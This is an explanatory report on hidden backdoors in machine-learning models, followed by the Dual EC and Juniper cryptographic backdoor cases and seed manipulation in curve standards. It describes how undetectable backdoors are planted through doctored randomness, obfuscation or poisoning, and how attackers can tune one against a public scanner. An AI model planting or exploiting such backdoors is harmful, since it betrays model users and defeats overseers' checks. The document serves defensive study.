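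This puts a hard limit on behavioural testing. A bank could test such a model on millions of loan applications and measure exactly the same accuracy as the clean model's. Even someone who has seen a hundred altered applications approved through the backdoor cannot create another that works, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The guarantee is weaker against a tester who can read the weights. Such a tester still could not activate the backdoor, but might notice that part of the network checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that part. They think hiding it is plausible in some cases, and they show that a network only four layers deep can check certain signatures. However, they did not prove that the signature check would go unnoticed.

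### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their other main result matters more for shared base models, because it involves no visible addition to the model. It concerns an older and simpler kind of network, based on random features. The first layer of such a network consists of random numbers that training never changes. Only the output layer learns. For an input x, the model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

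where each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, each bᵢ is a random shift, and the wᵢ are the weights that the trainer fits to the data.

An honest trainer draws all the gᵢ and bᵢ independently. The dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction, then follows the standard training algorithm exactly, on the correct data. The resulting model looks ordinary and has ordinary accuracy, but anyone who knows the secret direction can make a small change to any input that reverses the sign of the cosines and so the model's answer.

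To detect this from the weights, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The tester sees many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of bell-curve numbers. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1)

for a secret direction s, a known factor γ and a small random error e. The task is to tell which. Taking the remainder modulo 1 wraps the values around so often that the pattern disappears for anyone who does not know s. Other researchers had already shown that solving this problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers depends on that being hard.

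Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For this result, they assume that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA here means detecting a faint extra variation that involves only a few of many variables.

These results are the clearest case of a model that passes the run question but fails the inputs question. Suppose Alder trained such a network with doctored random numbers and then published everything, including the numbers. A university that repeated the training would get the same model. Alder could even supply a correct mathematical proof that it had run the declared algorithm on the declared data. Users would still need assurance that Alder did not choose the random numbers itself, which a seed drawn in public can provide.

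This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature-based one. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key by subtracting one version from the other.

### Which models the theorems cover

The white-box theorems of 2022 do not show that an undetectable backdoor can be hidden in the weights of Alder's language model, because they apply only to networks with a single hidden layer of random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that these numbers come from a known distribution, which gives the proof a clear standard for what a clean model looks like. A language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive that training. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks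 Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the machine-learning researcher Ankur Moitra said he hoped the work would be a stepping stone to deeper and more complicated models.

Researchers also disagree about how useful the random-features backdoor is to its owner. Many classifiers have adversarial examples, inputs with a small change that produces a wrong answer, and anyone can look for those without a key. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 paper never analysed how well an attacker without the key could do, and report that an efficient one can outperform the key's owner. If so, the theorem shows that tampering with the random numbers can go unnoticed, but the random-features backdoor gives the tamperer no advantage over other attackers.

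Their own construction repairs this and extends the result to deep networks. It requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a matrix of bell-curve random numbers that training leaves alone, and it compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs by more than a limited factor β.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values in an image.

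The backdoor works in the opposite direction from an ordinary adversarial example. It lets the trainer take any input and produce a clearly different one to which the model gives almost the same output. In a system that matches images, such pairs could cause false matches or hide real ones. The dishonest trainer changes only how the random numbers for the first layer come about. The altered models then differ from honest ones by a statistical distance of roughly

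√(m/n),

and the trainer's advantage over any efficient outsider is at least roughly

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is 0.1 and the advantage is about 10²⁷ divided by β. The distance limits every test, even one with unlimited computing power, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable. At a distance of 0.1, a perfect tester might still do slightly better than guessing, but making n larger relative to m reduces that margin.

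Current language models don't meet the first condition, since training adjusts their first layer too. But the construction shows that depth alone offers no protection, because a network with many layers, all but one of them trained in the ordinary way, can still contain a secret that nobody can find.

### Results on language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. Program obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same thing but is very hard to understand. If developers do this, and if a strong form of obfuscation exists, a dishonest developer can add a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor to a neural network trained by any method. The paper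 extends the idea to language models with a further assumption about steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one. Developers do not normally obfuscate their weights this way, so heavy obfuscation alone would make a model on a download site suspicious.

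A weaker result exists for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a way to build cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that no efficient tester can activate the backdoor, even with full access to the file. The tester might still notice something unusual, so the construction is not white-box undetectable. But such a backdoor is a serious problem for a scanner like Microsoft's, which raises an alarm when it finds a working trigger.

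The theory also contains some good news. In October 2026 Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through poisoned training examples cannot obtain this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and teaches it to the model with m examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. If the training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise triggers. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser, with an error of at most

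max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₀ is how often the attacker's model misfires on normal inputs and ε₁ is how often it misses a trigger. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and 10,000 poisoned triggers. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. The attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' models scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

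Brook still cannot always find a poisoned backdoor. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and Brook would have none until somebody noticed an attack or a testing team happened to find one. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to look for examples in backdoors that needed several phrases to appear together. The tool worked well enough with up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten. Poisoned backdoors are hard to find because their triggers are rare, whereas cryptographic backdoors can stay hidden even from someone who has seen examples.

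The theorem does not cover backdoors that enter through the randomness of training, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs designed around a secret key. None of the cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko surveys enters through ordinary poisoned labels. A developer who controls the random seed and the weight file is therefore a much greater danger than an outsider who plants web pages.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

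If detection can fail, Brook might try to make any backdoor harmless without first finding out whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. The random number cancels out. Each of these three inputs is random, so all three answers are correct with probability about 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if somebody tampered with P so that it fails on x +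 y in particular, because we never run P on that input directly.

To apply this to a model, one needs to know how the right answers to different inputs relate to each other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the method works in three cases:

| What the correct answers must be close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | a complete clean model | fresh labelled data |
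| A linear function of n inputs | a clean answer for one input at a time | errors grow by a factor of about 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n inputs | a clean answer for one input at a time | errors grow by a factor of about n to a power proportional to d |

In each case the defender needs no access to the weights and no assumptions about the attacker's method. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. The final answers are guaranteed to be essentially the ones a clean model would have given.

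For a linear function of 1,000 inputs, the basic method multiplies errors by about 20,000, so it is useful only if the original model is extremely precise. If the noise in the true data is harmless, an improved version reduces this factor to roughly n^0.9 for n inputs, or about 500 for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants. Both results are theorems, and the researchers describe them as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. The theorems do not help Brook yet, because nobody has a formula that relates the right reply to one customer's letter to the right replies to other, random letters.

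**Smoothing at run time** asks less of the data. Instead of evaluating the model h at the input x alone, the defender averages its answers at many points near x:

h_smooth(x) = average of h(x + noise).

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if the noise is clearly larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change no longer has much effect. The defence needs only a constant number of queries. But the defender has to know how large the change can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The 2024 paper also describes a simpler way around the defence. An attacker who wants to target one particular input can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near it, so that the average is wrong as well. Smoothing is also hard to apply to text, since adding a little noise to a sentence means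 changing its words.

**Further training** is the defence that Brook would carry out anyway, when it fine-tunes the model on its own letters, but it may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent cannot change. Each weight in the converted network has so much built-in redundancy that altering it slightly does not affect the output, so the slope of the error is zero and training changes nothing. Brook would soon notice a model that learned nothing from its letters. However, most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor resist further training even when the rest of the model is not frozen.

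Experiments with language models have also been discouraging. Anthropic built models with hidden triggers and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them, even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training to make a poisoned model output its own trigger, which developers could then use to remove the backdoor. These methods are worth trying on a model from an uncertain source, but none is guaranteed to work,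 and Brook would have no way to confirm that it had.

### Why the weights cannot prove their own origin

A scan gives Brook strong evidence if it finds a phrase that makes the model write insecure code, because Brook can try the phrase, see that it works, and reject the model. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Microsoft has published its method, so a careful attacker can build a similar scanner, run it in private, and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes. Attackers gain more from doing this as more buyers rely on the same scanner.

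In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the damaging pairs of inputs exist even when the trainer is honest, but they are too hard for anyone to find. A dishonest trainer generates the random numbers in a way that reveals one of these pairs to them. An honest trainer could have produced the same weights, so no examination of the file can establish whether the trainer knows such a pair.

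For a language model like Alder's, no one has proved anything as strong about a practical design. So far, scanners have caught many simple backdoors and missed others, and there is no reliable way to tell how many they have missed. Brook should still scan, because Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model and may well catch the cheap attacks of 2026. But to rule out doctored random numbers or a quiet edit to the weights, Brook needs evidence from outside the file about who chose the random numbers and what happened during training.

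## Dual EC: how published parameters carried a back door

Cryptographers have already dealt with published numbers that nobody could show to be safe by inspecting them. Dual EC is a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2006. It depends on two constants, and whoever chose them could have created a back door by keeping a secret that makes the generator's output predictable.

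### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

When a customer opens Brook's website, the browser and the server agree on a new secret key, which they make from random numbers and use to encrypt everything they send. Anyone who can predict those numbers can compute the key and read the traffic, however strong the encryption is.

A computer can collect only a little true randomness from physical sources, so a generator expands it into a long stream, much as Alder's training program expands a seed. At each request, the generator computes output from its internal state and then replaces that state with a new one. The formulas are public, so anyone who learns the state can compute all later output.

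In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen point out that some random numbers must stay secret while others are public. A server sends the public ones, called nonces, in the clear at the start of a connection. If the same generator then produces the server's secret key, an eavesdropper has seen output generated just before the key. It must therefore be infeasible to recover the generator's state from its output, but anyone who knows the secret behind Dual EC's constants can do this.

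### The algorithm and its secret

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. Two points can be added to give another point on the curve, and kP means k copies of the point P added together. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* explains that computing kP takes only about log₂(k) steps, because a computer can keep doubling. Finding k from P and kP is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on a well-chosen curve.

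NIST's standard fixes the curve and two points on it, P and Q. Let x(·) stand for the x-coordinate of a point. Starting from the state s, one round of Dual EC computes

r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ) without its top 16 bits

next s = x(rP).

On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, coordinates have 256 bits, so a round produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

The output comes from a multiple of Q and the next state from the same multiple of P. If nobody knows how P and Q are related, the first is no help in finding the second. But on these curves there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can recover the point rQ from the output and multiply it by d:

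d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.

The x-coordinate of rP is the next state. From then on, the attacker can run the public algorithm and get the same numbers as the victim. The attack does not reveal earlier outputs.

Such a pair of points is easy to create. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a designer who already has P can pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e. Q looks like any other point on the curve to everyone else.

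The 16 missing bits slow the attacker down only slightly. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to fill them in, only about half give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates. (Each x belongs to two points, but both lead to the same next state.) The attacker multiplies each candidate by d, works out what the generator would produce next, and compares that with the actual output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tried this with their own Q, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time. Comparing two bytes can occasionally leave more than one candidate, but the next few bytes rule out the wrong ones.

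### The same attack with small numbers

The algebra is easier to follow with whole numbers modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Ordinary multiplication takes the place of multiplying points, and there are no missing bits. The designer picks Q = 7 and the secret d = 13, and publishes Q together with P = 13 × 7 = 91. Suppose the victim's generator has reached r = 5. Then

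output = 5 × 7 = 35

next state = 5 × 91 = 455 = 51 (mod 101).

The victim sends 35 in the clear and keeps 51 secret. The designer sees 35 and computes 13 × 35 = 455, which is 51 modulo 101. The designer can then compute the next round's r = 51 × 91 = 96 and its output 96 × 7 = 66, also modulo 101, before the victim produces it.

Anybody could break this toy version by dividing modulo 101. Since 7 × 29 = 203 = 1 (mod 101), multiplying by 29 undoes multiplying by 7, and 91 × 29 gives 13. Trying all hundred possible values of d would also work. The real curve has no operation for dividing one point by another, and the best general methods known for finding d would need about 2¹²⁸ steps. An outsider therefore can't find d, but a designer who built the relation into the points already knows it.

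### How it became a standard

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, designed Dual EC. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had it in a draft by June 2004. That October, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson's answer, which Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, was that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could also have been generated by a standard public method, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That private key is the secret number that opens the back door. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen at the time why this was significant.

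Several people noticed the problem before NIST published the standard. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the back door, and ways to use and avoid it, in a patent application in January 2005. The application appeared online in July 2006, but hardly anyone paid attention to it until late 2013. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to the ANSI committee in 2005. Kelsey wrote in slides for NIST that it "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. The obvious remedy was to replace P and Q with points whose generation others could verify, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. The committee kept them and allowed implementers to generate their own.

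Other cryptographers objected to a different flaw, a measurable bias in the output. Kristian Gjøsteen demonstrated it in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result in May. Releasing far fewer bits per round would have stopped their attacks. It would also have closed the back door, because an attacker would have had to guess too many missing bits. NIST published the standard in June without that change.

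The wider public learned of the problem in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They did not know how Q had been chosen, so they could not tell whether the designer knew d. In November 2007, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* warned about the algorithm. Schneier did not understand why the NSA insisted on it when the trap door was so obvious. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC.

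After September 5, 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, it became clear that Dual EC was in use, though most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it. The New York Times wrote that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007, and that the agency had privately called its push for the standard "a challenge in finesse". Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that 66 of the 401 validated implementations on NIST's list included Dual EC, and that six of those 66 offered no other algorithm.

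RSA Security had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, its widely used software library. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA received $10 million in a deal that set this default. The figure came from two people familiar with the contract, and it was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several of the current and former employees Menn interviewed believed that government officials had misled the company. In a statement that Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to build in a known flaw. RSA said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. The denial does not rule out that RSA accepted the payment without knowing about the flaw.

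NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC within days of the newspaper reports, and NIST (2014) removed it from the draft revision of the standard the following April. A committee of outside advisers then examined how Dual EC had entered the standard and blamed a lack of expertise in parts of cryptography and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

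### What it costs to use the back door

Someone who knows d may still be unable to read web traffic, because real programs may reveal too little of the generator's output. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) measured how hard the attack would be against TLS, the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with https. They did not have the secret behind the official points, so they generated their own Q with a known d, put it into four TLS libraries, recorded connections and decrypted them.

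| Library and situation | Main difficulty for the attacker | Longest time on 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 missing bits | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 missing bits | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, earlier connections recorded | 32 missing bits | 63 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, one connection only | part of the output altered before sending | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | exact time in microseconds | about 1 second |
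| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown | exact time and process number | 83 minutes |

The differences come from small programming choices. Servers using BSAFE for Java send 28 consecutive bytes of output, two fewer than a full round, which makes the attacker's search 65,536 times longer. The C version happens to send two random values that together make up a full round. OpenSSL mixes the time, a counter and a process number into the state before each request, and every unknown bit of the counter doubles the attacker's work. Except for OpenSSL, breaking a connection typically costs between $0.00001 and $1 in electricity. The attacker only has to listen to the traffic, and can decrypt recordings of it years later.

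These times measure what the holder of d could do, not how many people were exposed. Of the libraries tested, only the two versions of BSAFE used Dual EC by default. The published version of OpenSSL had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual EC at all, so the researchers had to fix it first. They also scanned the internet for a mark that BSAFE for Java leaves in its connections and found it on 386 of 8 million servers. That count covers only one product on the standard web port, but it suggests that ordinary websites were seldom affected.

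### How an outsider took over Juniper's back door

The clearest known case of harm involved Juniper Networks, which had replaced the official Q with its own. Its NetScreen devices connect offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the public internet. The US government was among the customers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, to reconstruct what happened (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

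In October 2008 Juniper released ScreenOS 6.2, the first version to use Dual EC. The company intended Dual EC only to supply starting values for a second generator, X9.31, whose output would have hidden the raw Dual EC numbers. But the program tracked X9.31's progress with a shared counter, and the routine that called Dual EC set that counter to its final value. The loop that should have run X9.31 was therefore skipped, and the device used the raw Dual EC output still in memory. In the default setting this happened on every request, because the new release also called Dual EC each time, whereas the older version had refreshed X9.31 only once in 10,000 requests.

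The release also lengthened the nonces that a device sends at the start of a VPN connection from 20 to 32 bytes. The attack needs about 26 bytes, so it would have been infeasible with 20. The device now generated a supply of nonces in advance, so the nonce for a connection usually came out of the generator before that connection's secret key. An eavesdropper who knew d could therefore often decrypt a connection without seeing any other traffic.

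As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, and nobody outside the company knows why. Juniper has not explained how it generated its Q. Anyone who knew the matching d could read customers' VPN traffic from 2008 on.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The edit changed only the x-coordinate and the expected answer for the built-in self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Anyone who had been able to exploit Juniper's original Q lost that ability, and the intruder presumably gained the same ability with the new one. Juniper shipped the altered constant in its official releases for more than three years. By April 2013 somebody had also added a fixed password that gave administrator access to the devices.

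Customers had no practical way to notice the new Q. Nobody without d could distinguish the altered version's output from the earlier version's, so no statistical test of the output could have revealed the change. Checking that the software came from Juniper would not have helped either, because Juniper itself shipped the altered version. An Alder engineer who edits the weights before the company signs them would create a similar problem. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use had already missed that X9.31 never ran.

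Juniper did not know that its point had been replaced. After the Snowden reports, it assured customers in October 2013 that ScreenOS used the company's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then the devices were using the intruder's point, and ScreenOS had been skipping the X9.31 step since 2008. On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. Its first repair restored the old Q. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

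To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. Some other configurations would have resisted the attack. With the older version of the key-exchange protocol, for example, a strong password shared in advance by both ends still protects the connection.

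Sixteen members of Congress wrote to Juniper in 2020 because it had never publicly accounted for the incident, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*. Juniper Networks (2020) replied that it attributed the break-in to a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit and that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided it. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the claim about Dual EC technically true, since the intruders did not get in through it. But they apparently used their access to modify Dual EC so that they could spy on customers. The NSA told Wyden's office in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it could not find the report. It also declined to comment for Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New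 Details on Hackers*.

### Who knows the secret number

Nobody has published d for the official points or shown publicly that the NSA has it. NIST has always denied intending to weaken the standard. Its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* (2013) says NIST "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and notes that the law requires it to consult the NSA. In his drafts, Kelsey asks NSA staff to check passages about elliptic curves that he did not feel competent to judge, which is consistent with NIST having trusted the NSA too much.

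According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, told a conference in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He said others were free to use their own parameters. He also said no one had met his challenge to critics to generate parameters and recover the output in real life, although Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had published a demonstration of this a month earlier.

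The standard contained an optional procedure for generating new points. Kelsey told the Real World Crypto conference (Kelsey, 2015) that designers could use it to prove they didn't know a back door, but that nobody seemed ever to have done so. NIST had given designers little reason to use it, since it recommended the original points "to avoid using potentially weak points" and required them for certification under FIPS 140-2, the government's standard for cryptographic products. Juniper used a different Q, but there was no public account of where it came from, so customers had to trust Juniper instead of the NSA.

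Michael Wertheimer of the NSA defended the agency in a mathematics journal in February 2015. Green, Schneier and about thirty others replied in the Notices of the AMS (2015) that his article never directly denied that a back door existed. They cite the NSA's "challenge in finesse" remark, the payment to make the algorithm a default, and the fact that the agency suppressed discussion of how to generate the points. They also argue that the standard makes no mathematical sense unless its purpose was the back door. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the generator was biased and far slower than its rivals. They add that an NSA employee co-wrote a 2008 proposal to make TLS send longer random values, which would have made the back door much easier to use.

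This is strong circumstantial evidence that the NSA created the points with a known d. It is weaker evidence that the agency ever used d, because no decrypted connection has come to light. An honest designer could have picked a private key, computed Q from it and discarded it, and the published Q would look the same. Q is like the random numbers in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, where the weights also don't reveal whether the trainer kept a secret.

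### What makes a shared parameter suspect

Dual EC was a good target because many products used the official points, and one value of d would have worked against all those using the same curve. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a random Q for each copy of the generator, so that no single secret would work against every copy. Developers who share a base model can't do the equivalent, because sharing it means starting from the same weights.

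NIST also published Q as a 256-bit coordinate without explaining where it came from. P was the curve's usual base point, although people have raised similar doubts about the seeds behind NIST's curves. If Alder publishes a seed and says only that it is random, Brook likewise can't tell how Alder chose it.

Finally, only whoever held the secret could use it. A designer who weakens a standard in a way that anyone can discover also endangers its own side, and the NSA had American government systems to protect. With a relation like P = dQ, a designer can recommend the product to allies and still read an enemy's messages. The doctored random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' networks were meant to give a dishonest trainer the same kind of private advantage. But an intruder can take over such an advantage, as happened at Juniper. The intruder there did not need to learn the old d, only to get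 write access to the file that contained Q.

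## Deriving public parameters so that anyone can recompute them

Cryptographers already had a method for generating verifiable points when the ANSI committee decided to keep the original points for Dual EC. In this method, the designer of a standard publishes a seed, hashes it, and computes the parameter from the hash. Anyone can then repeat the computation and compare the result with the published parameter.

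Hashing prevents the author from working backwards. The designer of Dual EC could choose the secret first and compute Q from it. If the x-coordinate of Q had to be the hash of a published seed, the designer would also have had to find a seed with exactly that hash, which is infeasible. Starting from the seed gives a point whose relation to P not even the designer knows. Schneier reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that people at the time thought the hash function would destroy any structure planted in the seed.

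### What a checker recomputes

The best-known parameters of this kind are the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. They help to secure much of the web, and probably Brook's site too. The five main curves have equations of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

with a different prime p for each curve. The suspicion concerned b, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains. As far as anyone knows, nearly every b gives a secure curve, but somebody with secret knowledge might be able to pick one that weakens the encryption.

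The NSA supplied a 160-bit seed for each curve, and a standard called ANSI X9.62 fixes the route from the seed to b. For P-256, a checker would proceed like this:

1. Hash the seed with the hash function SHA-1, which gives 160 bits.
2. Add 1 to the seed and hash again, because 160 bits are too few. Join the two results and cut them to length to get a number c.
3. Check that b²c = −27 (mod p).
4. Count the points on the curve and check that their number is prime.

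If everything matches, b comes from the seed, but the checker still doesn't know where the seed came from. ANSI X9.62 describes such curves as generated "verifiably at random", but the checker can verify only the hashing. The NSA could have picked the seed at random or after trying a billion others, and the four steps would give the same result.

### How far a private seed search gets

An author who can't work backwards can still search forwards. Suppose a share q of all possible parameters has a weakness that only the author can recognise. A single seed misses it with probability 1 − q, and N independent seeds all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of finding at least one weak parameter is therefore

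1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN).

If one parameter in a million is weak and the author tries a million seeds, the chance of finding at least one that produces a weak parameter is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Five million seeds raise it to 99.3%. The author then publishes the seed that worked and deletes the rest.

| Share of parameters that are weak | Chance with a million seeds | Chance with a billion seeds |
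|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, an author who tries N parameters can expect to find one with a property that about one in N has. A million tries is not many, since a thousand processors could find and test 1.44 million curves in a day if each curve took one processor a minute.

A search only helps the author if they can tell when it has succeeded. It would not have helped the designer of Dual EC if Q had been produced by hashing, because the designer could not have computed d for any such Q. For curves, a search is dangerous when a weakness is rare but easy to spot for those who know about it.

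### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

An author can give up the choice of seed by taking it from a well-known number, such as the first digits of π. Cryptographers call these nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. The constants in the hash function SHA-256, for instance, come from the square roots and cube roots of the first prime numbers. Nobody could have planted anything in the digits of π, so N appears to fall to one.

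Rigidity extends the idea from a single number to the whole design. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes it as stating one's goals openly and then making only obvious, rational choices, leaving no room to steer towards a weak result. He thinks rigidity is overrated. Reasonable people disagree about which choice is best, and a clever author can argue rationally for many different ones.

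Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues worked out how much room this leaves in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), usually known as the BADA55 study. They describe it as an assessment of what sabotage would cost, not as a history of which standards somebody has sabotaged. In their model an authority named Jerry generates a curve E, a point P and supporting data S, such as a seed. The public accepts the curve if

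A(E, P, S) = 1,

where A stands for whatever the public requires. Jerry can publish any curve that passes A, so the attack depends on how many do.

The name comes from the researchers' demonstration curves, whose published coefficients contain the hexadecimal (base-16) digits BADA55. The string stands in for a secret weakness. Only about one in 284,000 random 256-bit numbers contains it, so an author who can produce it on demand clearly had many options to choose from.

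The procedure published by Brainpool, a German-led group that issued its own curves in 2005 as an alternative to NIST's, shows where the choice comes from. For the 224-bit curve, it works roughly as follows. It divides the constant e by 16, writes the result in binary, skips the digits already used for the 160-bit and 192-bit curves, and takes the next 160 as the seed. It then hashes the seed, adds 1, hashes again, joins the results and keeps 223 bits. If the curve fails the security conditions, the procedure adds 1 and continues.

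Every step sounds reasonable, and every step has alternatives that sound just as reasonable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an author could defend 20 constants, 5 places to start reading their digits, 10 hash functions, 10 ways of joining and cutting the hashes, 10 ways of moving on after a failure and 10 sets of security conditions. Then

N = 20 × 5 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000.

The author can run the million procedures in private and publish the one that gives a weak curve, with a short justification for each step. Readers see that procedure and its famous constant, but not the other procedures the author tried.

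Bernstein, Lange and colleagues found about this much freedom. Under a plausible model of what the public accepted from Brainpool, someone choosing a curve could target a weakness found in one curve in a million. They also examined criteria from Microsoft researchers, who avoided hashing and preferred the smallest b that gives a secure curve. Someone using these criteria still has to choose the form of the prime, the form of the equation and the exact security conditions, which gives enough freedom to target a weakness found in one curve in a hundred thousand.

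| What the public accepts | What the author can aim for |
|---|---|
| A curve and a seed that hashes to it | one in N, for as many seeds as the author can try |
| A seed from a famous constant (Brainpool model) | one in a million |
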